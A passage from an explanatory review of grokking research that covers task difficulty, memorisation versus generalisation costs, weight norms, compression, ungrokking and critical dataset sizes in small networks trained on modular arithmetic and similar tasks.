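- With one-hot vectors, which contain no information about the numbers, the network grokked.
- With vectors from an OpenAI language model, which carry general information about numbers as they appear in text, it also grokked.
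- With binary digits, which indicate size, test accuracy improved steadily during training.
- With sines and cosines at several frequencies, the network reached perfect training and test accuracy at the same time.

The rule and the answers are identical in all four cases, so the difference must come from how well the inputs suit the rule. General knowledge about numbers did not help. Binary digits stopped helping when Xu and colleagues switched from addition to multiplication, which confirms that an encoding's usefulness depends on the task.

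Even imperfect features can remove the delay. In another experiment, the label was the product of two inputs that were each 1 or −1, hidden among 79,998 small noise values. A large network fitted its 400 training examples by the fifth epoch but did not generalise until around the 80th. Xu and colleagues then trained a network of three neurons, which cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy because the rule needs four. When the large network started with the small network's features, it generalised without a delay.

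These experiments also led Xu and colleagues to suggest that the kernel regime may not be the only cause of the delay. The kernel changed by similar amounts over training with all four encodings, including the two that produced no grokking. Grokking also persisted on one-hot inputs after they carefully tuned the size of the initial weights, which should have shortened the kernel regime.

### Rules made of parts that don't work alone

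A rule can also be hard to find because each part helps little until the others are in place, as Dmitry suggested. Nanda and Lieberum studied a task of this kind in 2022. A transformer reads a random sequence in which one stretch occurs twice, such as 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9, and has to predict the repeated part. After the second 8, it should predict 3.

Their network had two layers of attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier positions in a sequence. To solve the task, a head in the first layer records which symbol came before each position. A head in the second layer uses those records to find the place that followed the earlier 8, and copies the symbol there. The first head is no use by itself, because in a random sequence one symbol doesn't help predict the next, and the second can't find the right place without the first. Early in training, improving either one barely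 lowers the loss, so training changes both slowly. As each head improves, further improvement in the other lowers the loss more, so both develop faster and faster.

When Nanda and Lieberum trained the network on fresh sequences throughout, which rules out memorising, the loss stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly. When they trained the same kind of network on only 512 sequences with weight decay, it grokked, memorising the sequences during the period when the fresh-data network had made little progress. They saw the same contrast with five-digit addition, where training on 700 of some ten billion possible examples produced grokking.

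This comparison is valuable because it measures how slowly the rule is learned without relying on the delay. The two networks may still learn the rule at different speeds, because a network that has already fitted its training set has much smaller errors to learn from than one that sees new examples at every step.

### Too hard to grok

Beyond some level of difficulty, the network memorises and never finds the rule. The 100th eigenvector was one example, and an apparently minor change to a network can have the same effect. Pearce and colleagues found that their mod 67 network failed to generalise, even with weight decay, if they trained its input and output weights directly. It generalised only when they wrote at least one of the two sets as a product of smaller matrices. The directly trained network could express the same rule, but training did not find it.

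Whether a model learns a rule also depends on how many other features it has to work with. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, gave a model a fixed set of waves as features and trained only the weights that combine them. The task was subtraction modulo 97, with 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs used for training. One of the waves corresponds exactly to a − b, so the solution was available from the start. The model generalised perfectly with 1,089 waves, but with 4,225 it got only 18.5 per cent of the unseen pairs right. Test accuracy did not catch up after a delay at any of the sizes tested.

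The model either learned the rule promptly or never learned it, depending on the extra waves. The random bits in Miller and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, but they lengthened the delay before generalisation rather than preventing it. Kam and colleagues attribute the failure to generalise to weight decay, which at their setting suppressed the correct solution before it could emerge. They expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero, and they acknowledge that linear models with random features can grok.

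In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian and colleagues argue that a task can be too hard for grokking even when the network generalises. The amount of training data needed to determine the rule grows with the complexity of the task, while the amount at which the weights that fit the training set also fit the test set grows with the capacity of the model. If the task is so complex that the first amount exceeds the second, then by the time there is enough data to learn the rule, fitting the training set already means generalising, so the delay doesn't appear at any amount of data. The remedy they propose is to make the task simpler. On this account, making a problem harder can remove grokking, so harder problems don't always produce longer delays.

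### Can difficulty be measured in advance?

If the only sign of a hard problem were a long delay, the condition would be circular: grokking would occur on hard problems, and hard problems would be the ones that grok. Several of the quantities above avoid this, because researchers can compute them from an untrained network. Alignment is one, although it requires the labels of the test examples. Kumar and colleagues also propose a score that uses only the training set:

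difficulty = yᵀK⁻¹y,

where K is the initial kernel table and y the training labels. In the kernel regime this is roughly the squared distance that the weights have to travel to fit the labels. In the two-example case it is 1.1 when the labels agree and 10 when they differ.

However, this score depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the output by α multiplies every kernel value by α², which divides the score by α². With α = 10, the scores of 1.1 and 10 become 0.011 and 0.1. The score can compare two sets of labels for the same network, but it would rank networks with different output scales in the wrong order, because a larger α lowers the score but makes the delay longer. Alignment doesn't have this problem because the factor of α² cancels.

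Neither quantity can detect the upper limit. A table of random answers would also be poorly aligned with the starting features, and no network could generalise from it. Low alignment rules out immediate generalisation but leaves open whether the network will grok or memorise permanently. Telling these apart requires knowing something about the rule. Kam and colleagues had an exact test, a formula that determines whether a given set of waves contains a given rule. It shows, for instance, that no limited band of frequencies contains multiplication. But passing this test did not guarantee that training would find the rule. For tasks that consist of completing the multiplication table of a finite group, which include modular addition, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reports that one can calculate before training which features the network must eventually find. This calculation does not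 give the training time needed to find them.

The delay is a poor substitute for these measures, because researchers can change it without changing the task. In one set of runs on modular addition, Kumar and colleagues took a transformer that grokked, removed the delay by raising weight decay from 1 to 5, then restored it by raising α from 0.5 to 1.4. Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, changed only the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent moves weights quickly in some directions and very slowly in others, and they argue that the rule often depends on the slow ones. In a simple model where one input has a much smaller variance, ε, than the other, the delay can be on the order of 1/ε steps, or about 1,000 steps for ε = 0.001. Their algorithm keeps the directions of each update but makes the speeds equal. On modular addition, modular multiplication and parity,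 it generalised within a few epochs, far sooner than ordinary gradient descent.

Difficulty depends on the task, the network, how the inputs are encoded and the training method. Within a fixed setup, the condition that the problem must be hard can be tested. It implies that better-aligned features should shorten the delay, and they did in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Nobody has yet identified a threshold, for alignment or any other score, below which a new task can be expected to grok.

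## What it costs to memorise and what it costs to generalise

The difficulty of a problem explains why a network memorises first, but not why it later stops using a memorised solution that already fits every training example. The usual explanation is that the memorised solution is less efficient than the general rule.

### The argument step by step

Varma and colleagues begin by comparing a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. The second network can't produce equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. If it did, it would also fit the original D examples with that smaller norm, and training on those should have found it. So an extra example either leaves the norm needed for a given logit size unchanged or raises it. This step assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest norm, which real training often fails to do.

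The generalising circuit for modular addition already gives the correct answer for every pair of numbers, so adding a training example does not change its weights. Its parameter norm at a given logit, N_gen, therefore stays the same as the training set grows.

A memorising circuit usually gets a new example wrong. Suppose a network has fitted 3,830 pairs of the mod 113 table with a logit of 10 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.005. If it then gives a wrong answer for a new pair a logit of 10 and the correct answer 0, the loss on that pair is about 10. This adds 0.0026 to the average loss over the training set, raising it by half. Lowering the loss again requires storing the new answer, which takes extra parameter norm. A memorising circuit would get a new answer right only about once in 113 tries, so it has to store nearly every new example, and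 N_mem rises with D.

A network can memorise some new examples without storing more answers. Varma and colleagues mention that it can memorise a + b and b + a as a single entry. When 30 per cent of the table is used for training, about 30 per cent of the training pairs have their mirror image in the training set too, so this reduces the number of answers to store by about 15 per cent. That number still grows with the data, but a little more slowly.

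Lastly, weight decay favours the circuit with the smaller weight norm when both fit the training set equally well, as in the simulation with two lookup tables. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar effect for networks in general. When weight decay is very weak, the weights first settle on a fit to the training data and then move slowly towards a fit with a smaller norm. This second phase begins after a time inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay.

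Varma and colleagues compare the parameter norms that different circuits need to produce the same logits, because the ratio of logit to norm changes when a circuit is scaled up. In a simple two-layer network, doubling every weight doubles the norm but quadruples the output. A circuit with a logit of 5 at a norm of 10 then has a logit of 20 at a norm of 20, so its ratio rises from 0.5 to 1 although it is the same circuit.

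### Counting in bits

One way to see how quickly memory becomes expensive is to count the bits needed to write down the training labels. Song and Ye call this the dataset complexity:

dataset complexity = n × log₂(V),

where n is the number of training labels and V is the number of symbols each label could be. The formula treats the labels as if they followed no rule.

Division modulo 113 has 12,656 equations, because any of 113 numbers can be divided by any of the 112 that are not zero. Each answer from Song and Ye's networks is one of 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so a label takes log₂(115) = 6.85 bits. Storing the labels for half the equations, 6,328 of them, takes about 43,300 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes, and each further label adds 6.85 bits.

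This is a worst case, because a network can save some bits by learning the easy parts of the table, such as the divisions of zero. But those divisions account for about 56 training labels, or 380 bits, less than 1 per cent of the total.

The full rule is far shorter. In Python, the expression `a*pow(b,-1,113)%113` computes every entry in the table. Its 19 characters take 152 bits at eight bits each, about as many as 22 labels. Training on the whole table instead of half would add 43,300 bits of answers but would not change the expression.

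For three-bit parity, the rule has to identify three positions out of thirty. There are 4,060 possibilities, so specifying one takes log₂(4,060), or almost exactly 12 bits. Each label is either odd or even and takes one bit, so memorising the labels of the 1,200 training sequences that Pearce and colleagues used would take 1,200 bits, a hundred times as many. Guessing each label first would not reduce this, even though about half the guesses would be right, because recording whether a guess was right also takes one bit.

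DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, connect this kind of count to the minimum description length principle. According to the principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model.

A lookup table reduces the second term to zero, but describing the table takes as many bits as the data did, so the total is no smaller. A rule that fits the data also reduces the second term to zero, and it saves bits if its description is shorter than the list of labels.

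The bit counts for the two rules leave a good deal out. Twelve bits are enough only for someone who already knows that the label is the parity of three positions, and the Python expression relies on arithmetic that the language supplies. A neural network has to build all of this out of weights. If a network needed only 152 bits to represent the rule for modular addition, generalising would take fewer bits than memorising from 23 examples onwards, but Varma and colleagues' transformers needed hundreds of examples to keep generalising on that task.

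### Why bits and parameter norm can disagree

A solution that is short to describe may still have large weights. DeMoss and colleagues give the example of two networks, one with every weight equal to 1 and the other with every weight equal to 10. Both are very simple, but the second has ten times the parameter norm.

The two measures are connected through how much a single weight can store. DeMoss and colleagues use a simplified formula for a positive weight:

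information = log₂(largest size / precision).

A weight that ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has about 100 distinguishable values and can hold 6.6 bits. If weight decay keeps it below 0.5, it can hold only 5.6 bits. But if the network can also use steps of 0.005, the weight can hold 6.6 bits again. Smaller weights therefore hold less information only if their precision stays the same. In DeMoss and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with weight decay still kept information in the fine detail of their weights.

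The parameter norm tracks the number of stored bits more closely when each memorised example uses its own weights. In an idealised case where storing one answer at a given logit always adds the same amount to the sum of squared weights, the weight-decay penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples, as the number of bits does. The norm is the square root of that sum, so it doubles when the number of examples quadruples. With a rule that uses the same weights for every example, further examples add nothing to the penalty. Real networks also share weights between memorised examples, so the proportion won't be exact, but this is the basic reason to expect the norm and the number of bits to rise and fall together.

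Different weight penalties can favour different solutions. Suppose a model has two weights, x₁ and x₂, and a single training example, which requires 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. The rule behind the data is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4 fits the example equally well and is wrong about most others. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so it favours the wrong solution, which has a sum of 0.8 against 1 for the rule. A penalty on absolute values favours the rule, with a total of 1 against 1.2.

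*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) examines tasks where the correct solution has few non-zero parts. Weight decay reduced the norm and the test error changed abruptly, but the model did not reach the correct solution, because the solution with the smallest norm only memorised the data. Rules therefore do not always have smaller norms than memorised answers, and the two have to be compared for each kind of task and network.

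### Measuring both costs

Varma and colleagues tested this for addition modulo 113 using one-layer transformers. They needed networks with only one of the two circuits. They isolated the memorising circuit by replacing all the training labels with random ones, which leaves no rule to learn. For the generalising circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept only networks in which more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric terms described earlier.

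They then varied the random starting weights, the strength of weight decay and the number of examples. They recorded the logit of the correct answer and the parameter norm for each trained network. They then sorted the networks into six groups by logit and looked at how the norm changed with dataset size within each group.

The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size for the random labels but stayed flat for the rule. This result supports the cost argument most directly, because it tests both the claim about memorising and the claim about generalising at fixed logits.

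The measurements varied a lot between networks with different starting weights. Varma and colleagues suspect that training finds different versions of each circuit, some more efficient than others. In the rotation method, for example, efficiency may depend on which frequencies the network uses. The variation was large enough to hide the basic relationship between norm and logits. Across all the generalising networks, a larger norm did not seem to go with larger logits, but it did when they compared runs that differed only in weight decay.

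The memorising circuits varied much more in efficiency than the generalising ones, and the best of them were more efficient than some generalising circuits. Generalising circuits are therefore only typically more efficient, and the dataset size at which they become so differs from run to run.

The method has three weaknesses. Random labels probably make memorising look somewhat less efficient than it is, because a + b and b + a no longer have the same answer and the network has to store them separately. The flat curve for the rule comes only from datasets large enough for the rule to have taken over almost completely, so we can't tell from it how efficient a rule learned from very few examples would be. The size of the correct logit also measures a circuit's performance imperfectly. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the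 loss depends on how far the correct logit exceeds the others.

### What a falling norm can tell us

If the rule needs a smaller parameter norm than memorising does, the norm should fall when a network switches to the rule, and it often does. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tracked the norm in 20 small networks learning modular addition or division. Fourteen of them generalised after a substantial delay, and in all of these the norm was lower when test accuracy passed 95 per cent than when the network had fitted its training set. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42.

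A fall in the total norm is weaker evidence than Varma and colleagues' comparison, though, because the logits change at the same time and some of the weights may not be useful. In one grokking run they examined closely, the norm peaked around step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the norm fell while the logits from both circuits rose. Varma and colleagues think training may have been removing irrelevant weights, which would lower the norm without any switch from memorising to generalising. Test loss didn't start to fall until about step 3,500.

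It's also unclear whether a smaller norm helps a network find the rule, or whether finding the rule lets the network reduce its norm without losing accuracy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) examines this question and reports that networks generalised quickly and reliably when the researchers kept rescaling the weights to a roughly constant norm. The paper attributes this to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights.

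In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found the weight norm at which networks generalised on modular addition when the norm was free to change. They then trained networks with the norm held throughout at values between 0.85 and 1.15 times that level. The networks grokked at every value in this range, but took exponentially longer at higher ones. Generalising therefore doesn't require the norm to fall to a particular threshold.

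This result is compatible with the cost argument. When the norm is fixed, a network can still lower its loss by producing larger logits with the same norm, which favours the more efficient circuit. But Truong and colleagues did not measure the efficiency of the two circuits, so their experiment doesn't show that this happened.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that some networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay generalise while their norm rises, and concludes that a shrinking norm is not necessary for grokking. However, this evidence compares the final norm with the norm at the start of training, whereas the cost argument compares two circuits at equal logits. Without weight decay, nothing stops the logits from growing, so the norm could rise even as the network moved to a more efficient circuit. The runs do rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which weight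 decay alone drives the change.

### Compressing the network

DeMoss and colleagues instead compressed networks during training and recorded the file sizes. No method can find the shortest possible description of a network, but any compressed file that reproduces the network's behaviour gives an upper limit on the length of that description.

They learned little from compressing the weights directly, because most of the file consisted of random detail left over from the starting weights. They therefore simplified each network first, by rounding the weights to a coarser grid and replacing the weight matrices with approximations that need fewer numbers. They searched for the combination that gave the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a set tolerance, then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard file-compression program. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than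 with simpler methods.

They applied this to transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 from 20 or 30 per cent of the examples. When networks were trained with regularisation, their compressed size rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the size rose and stayed high, and the networks did not generalise during the experiment.

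This is useful independent evidence, because file size doesn't depend on the parameter norm or on knowing the rotation method in advance. But it covers the whole network, so it doesn't separate the space used for memorising from the space used for the rule. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of data for a given task, so it couldn't test whether memorising takes more space with each added example.

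There are two further reasons for caution. The networks in the main plots were trained with weight decay and an additional penalty that favours matrices the method compresses well, so some of the fall in file size may come from the penalty itself. When DeMoss and colleagues simplified the networks by rounding alone, the rise and fall was not visible for addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. The tolerance in the main plots was also generous. If the original loss is near zero and is an average over examples, a change of 1 allows the simplified network to give a typical correct answer a probability of only 37 per cent. However, DeMoss and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried other tolerances.

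*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that several other indicators of complexity fall together when a network generalises on modular arithmetic, though it offers compression only as a hypothesis about transformers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the minimum description length principle to neural networks, whose weights are partly redundant. This gives some theoretical support for measuring complexity by compressed size.

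### Training on wrong answers

A network can reproduce wrong training answers only from memory, so they can reveal how much it is still storing. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2024) used this in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, where they replaced some of the training labels in modular arithmetic with random ones.

In their main example, Doshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, and corrupted 35 per cent of the labels. Storing the roughly 1,650 wrong answers takes about 10,900 bits, at log₂(97) = 6.6 bits each, and learning to add doesn't reduce that number.

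The result depended on weight decay:

- With none, the network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both the training and test sets. It had learned to add and had also memorised the wrong answers.
- With a weight decay of 5, it still generalised but kept only some of the wrong answers.
- With a weight decay of 15, test accuracy was close to 100 per cent and training accuracy was about 65 per cent, the share of labels that were correct. On the corrupted pairs, the network gave the true answer instead of the one it had been trained on.

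With regularisation, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training and test sets. It later stopped reproducing the wrong answers in the training set, and its training accuracy suddenly fell.

Doshi and colleagues also found that the network kept the memorised answers and the rotation method in different neurons. Neurons that contribute to the rotation method have weights that vary as regular waves, so the researchers scored each neuron from 1/97, for weights spread evenly over all frequencies, to 1, for weights concentrated in a single frequency. In the network without weight decay, the scores formed two separate groups. When the researchers removed neurons starting with the lowest scores, the network lost the memorised wrong answers and test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the highest scores, the network lost its test accuracy but kept the wrong answers.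 With strong weight decay, the low-scoring neurons almost disappeared.

These experiments show that weight decay keeps penalising the network for storing answers, but not for correct examples that the rule already covers. However, they test something slightly different from the original argument. In ordinary grokking, the network can drop its stored answers and still fit the whole training set. Here, dropping them made the fit worse, so weight decay had to outweigh a loss in training accuracy, which helps explain why it had to be set so high. Weight decay also penalises the rule. When Doshi and colleagues raised weight decay further, some networks learned to add and then lost the ability as their weights shrank towards zero.

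One-layer transformers and three-layer networks also moved from memorising towards generalising as weight decay increased, and they dropped all the wrong answers only with weight decay. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of neurons during training, instead left the memorising neurons in the two-layer network but reduced their influence.

### Does the rule's cost really stay the same?

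The claim that a rule needs nothing extra to handle new examples is most likely to hold when the rule covers every case from the start. In addition modulo 113, for example, the same method works for every pair of numbers.

Truong and colleagues' measurements fit this, although they did not hold the logits fixed. For addition modulo 59, they trained on between 30 and 65 per cent of the table and recorded the norm at which test accuracy reached 90 per cent. That norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 across these training set sizes.

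The norm rose with the size of the problem, from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97. That is 1.6 times as high for a table with eleven times as many entries. A network has to represent each additional number, so a rule that covers more numbers needs a larger norm, even if seeing more examples of the same numbers doesn't increase it.

New examples can also show that a rule was too simple. Suppose someone changes the mod 113 table so that the answer is one higher whenever both numbers are above 100. This affects 144 of the 12,769 pairs. A training set with 1 per cent of the table would contain one or two of them, and the solution needing the fewest bits would probably be ordinary addition plus those memorised exceptions. A training set with 30 per cent would contain about 43. Memorising those would take nearly 300 bits, and learning the exception as part of the rule might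 take fewer. In that case, the extra data would have increased the number of bits needed for the best general rule.

The cost argument can still hold, because it only needs the rule's cost to grow more slowly than the cost of memorising, and a rule that is refined occasionally can meet that requirement. But if almost every new example brings its own exception, as the corrupted labels did, refining the rule costs at least as much as memorising. Varma and colleagues' flat curve can't show where most tasks fall between these extremes, because it comes from a task in which the rule never needs refining.

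## How little data is too little

In Varma and colleagues' theory, the lower limit for grokking is the critical dataset size, at which memorising the examples and applying the rule are equally efficient. A network trained on fewer examples should not generalise however long it trains. If the training set is larger, a network that has memorised it should eventually switch to the rule.

### Where the costs cross

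Return to the idealised case in which every stored answer adds the same amount, here called c, to the sum of squared weights. At a given logit,

N_mem² = c × D and N_gen² = G,

where G is the fixed cost of the rule. The costs are equal when

D_crit = G / c.

In a made-up example where G is 900 and c is 0.6, the critical size is 1,500 examples. The rule needs a parameter norm of 30 for any training set size, while memorising needs about 21 for 750 examples and about 42 for 3,000.

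The formula does not include α, the strength of weight decay. With 750 examples, the penalty is α × 225 for memorising and α × 450 for the rule. Doubling α doubles both, so memorising still has the smaller penalty. Stronger weight decay also makes the network settle at smaller logits, so the argument assumes that the circuit with the smaller penalty at one logit size has the smaller penalty at every size. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would be the same for any nonzero weight decay.

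Weight decay can still change how long generalising takes. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, so doubling weight decay would halve the delay. In Kataria's fit to 297 runs that grokked, doubling it shortened the time to generalise by only about a third.

### Losing the rule

If memorising is more efficient than using the rule below the critical size, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues tested this by training transformers on all 12,769 pairs of the mod 113 addition table and then continuing on a small subset. The rule fits any subset perfectly, so the network could have kept it. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but on small subsets test accuracy fell, often to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking.

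Ungrokking is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill during further training. This usually happens when the network trains on something new, but here the researchers only removed examples. They also predicted that forgetting would set in sharply around one dataset size, and that this size would not depend on weight decay. Neither prediction follows from a general tendency to forget, and both held. Final test accuracy dropped steeply around one subset size, and the accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical.

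In a more detailed set of runs, the researchers used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3 to 12 per cent of the table), with ten networks at each size. Some networks trained on 800 to 1,000 pairs (6 to 8 per cent) settled at a test accuracy of about 70 per cent. They also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic tasks and on tasks that involve combining permutations. Weight decay did not affect the threshold on most, but not all, of these tasks.

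### Generalising halfway

Near the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, and a network might use both. The theory allowed for this partial generalisation but did not require it, because the outcome in the simulation with two lookup tables depends on κ. A memory table that costs 10 per cent more than the rule table still gets three-quarters as much weight when κ is 1.2, but none when κ is 2 or more.

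Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking, their term for a delayed rise to a middling test accuracy. They trained ten new networks at each of twenty training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 11.7 to 16.1 per cent of the table. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size because training at smaller sizes takes so long. They relied on chance to produce some networks in which the rule was unusually inefficient or memorising unusually efficient. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking, and one network ended at 83 per cent test accuracy.

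Those six networks may not have finished changing. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising perfectly. In one hand-picked run with 1,532 pairs (12 per cent), test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then suddenly dropped, and test accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule. They guess that, with more time, many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalised fully, and many of those that had only memorised would have generalised at least partly.

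The two experiments also gave different thresholds. A network that started with the rule could end at about 70 per cent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights did so with about 2,000. If the critical size depended only on the task and the type of network, these numbers should agree. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which version of each circuit the network finds.

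They also compared networks that began with the rule and networks that began from random weights on small datasets. Those that began with the rule always ended with a lower training loss, so the others had missed a better solution. When a network that began from random weights fails to generalise, then, memorising does not necessarily give a lower loss than the rule. The rule may just be too hard to reach from random weights.

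The theory's qualitative predictions have been more accurate than its quantitative ones. In an online discussion of the paper, Varma and colleagues report that they had expected logits and parameter norms in real networks to follow the same power law as in their simulation, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this.

### Too little data to fix the representation

A year earlier, Liu and colleagues had explained the threshold differently, as the smallest amount of data that determines the right representation, meaning the arrangement of the numbers inside the network. Their explanation doesn't depend on whether memorising is more efficient than generalising.

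They worked this out in a toy model of ordinary addition, without a modulus. The model assigns each number k a vector E_k, adds the vectors for the two inputs and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. Both have the answer 4, so if the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, a model that gets both examples right must have

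E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃.

Any two training pairs with the same answer give an equation that makes their four vectors form a parallelogram. With enough of these equations, the vectors must be evenly spaced along a line, and the model can then answer pairs it has not seen. For example, it gets 5 + 9 right if it has learned 6 + 8, because both pairs of vectors add up to the same point.

Liu and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 5, which form 21 pairs if i + j and j + i count as one. These equations are enough:

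- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 give E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁.
- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 give E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃.
- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 give E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃.
- 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 give E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄.

If 0 is at position 0 and 1 is at position 1, the first equation puts 2 at position 2. The next two together put 3 at position 3 and 4 at position 4, and the last puts 5 at position 5. These equations use only seven different pairs (the paper gives eight, but counts 2 + 4 twice). The decoder must also have been trained on each answer at least once, because the seven pairs would establish that 0 + 5 and 2 + 3 have the same answer, but not what that answer is.

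The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set leaves the line as the only possibility, and found that it rises sharply when the set contains around 40 per cent of the pairs, or 22. In their experiments, the time networks needed to form a nearly perfect line also changed sharply at around 40 per cent.

The same model explains why generalising takes longer with less data. If the vectors move gradually to satisfy the equations, the slowest part of the error shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every

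1 / (λ₃ × η) steps,

where η is the learning rate and λ₃ measures how strongly the equations constrain the least constrained part of the arrangement. (λ₁ and λ₂ are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no equation.) With a learning rate of 0.001, this takes 5,000 steps if λ₃ is 0.2 and 50,000 if it is 0.02. Below the threshold, λ₃ is usually zero, and the line never forms.

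Enough data doesn't guarantee generalisation, even in the toy model. When Liu and colleagues mapped their four outcomes for addition, they trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, well above the threshold, and varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay. They classified each run by whether it reached 90 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps:

| Outcome | Training accuracy reaches 90% | Test accuracy reaches 90% | Gap between the two |
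|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

A decoder that learned quickly could fit the training answers while the vectors were still scattered, and if the vectors learned slowly, the model only memorised. Comprehension required the vectors to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. A fast decoder with strong weight decay led to confusion. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and the researchers interpreted it as a sign of poorly chosen settings.

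### Which explanation fits better

Varma and colleagues argue that the representation theory can't explain semi-grokking, because it predicts perfect generalisation once there is enough data. This objection seems weak, because an arrangement that is only partly right can produce partial accuracy. Liu and colleagues show one network with 90 per cent test accuracy in which only 60 per cent of the possible parallelograms had formed. In the online discussion, Varma and colleagues themselves say that the theory makes no prediction about semi-grokking, and that ungrokking is the evidence against the theory.

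Ungrokking is harder to reconcile with the theory. A line satisfies the equations from every possible training pair, so it also satisfies those from any subset. Once the vectors are on a line, removing examples doesn't push them off it. With too little data, the network could drift away from the rule, but the theory gives no reason why it would. Weight decay could be the reason, since it pulls the network towards whichever solution has the smaller norm, but that is Varma and colleagues' explanation and not part of this theory.

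A rough count also suggests that, for addition modulo 113, networks need far more examples to learn the rule than are needed to determine it. Someone who knew that the table was addition modulo 113, but not which symbol stood for which number, would need about 1,225 bits of information, because there are about 2⁶¹² ways to assign the input symbols and as many for the answers. Each example supplies at most 6.8 bits, so the minimum is about 180 pairs, or 1.4 per cent of the table. A random sample would have to be somewhat larger, and a network also has to learn that the task is addition. But 180 is far below the roughly 1,500 pairs at which Varma and colleagues saw new networks begin to generalise.

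On the other hand, Liu and colleagues can explain why the delay grows as the data shrink, which Varma and colleagues list as an unsolved puzzle. The two explanations are compatible. A training set may have to be large enough to determine the rule and large enough to make the rule more efficient than memorising, in which case the minimum observed in experiments would be the higher of the two. In a table with only 55 entries, that could easily be the amount needed to determine the rule.

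### Never or not yet

Power and colleagues measured how quickly the delay grows as the training data shrinks. They trained networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into a third. There are 120 reorderings, which make 14,400 possible pairs. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the pairs, each percentage point of data they removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Removing five points therefore multiplies the time by between five and eight. If the trend continued for ten points, an experiment that took a day would take one to two months. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

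Kataria found a much gentler relationship for modular arithmetic, with the time to generalise proportional to the share of data raised to the power −2.04. Generalising therefore takes about four times as long when the data is halved, but only 1.45 times as long when the share falls from 30 to 25 per cent. The tasks differ, and so does the choice of runs, because Kataria's fit includes only networks that grokked before training ended. This leaves out the slowest networks near the threshold, which probably makes the curve look flatter than it is. A power law also gives a finite time for any amount of data, so it can't show where generalising becomes impossible.

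When the delay grows this quickly, any limit on training time will produce an apparent minimum amount of data. *When Data Falls Short* reports that networks did not grok modular addition or subtraction with 25 per cent of the table or less, and calls generalisation below that level impossible. Its longest runs at 20 per cent lasted 30,000 steps. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 12 per cent of a similar table, and it took 18 million steps to generalise fully, 600 times as long. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 20 per cent of the mod 97 table as its standard training set for producing grokking. The 25 per cent threshold therefore applies to the particular networks tested and the time they were trained for.

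*When Data Falls Short* shows that a network can generalise below that threshold with help. The researchers trained one network on 35 per cent of the mod 113 table until it grokked. They then trained a second on 20 per cent of the mod 107 table, partly to match the first network's output probabilities, and it generalised quickly. A network trained on 20 per cent of the table can therefore represent the rule. However, the probabilities contained information that the training answers did not, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second network would eventually have generalised without them.

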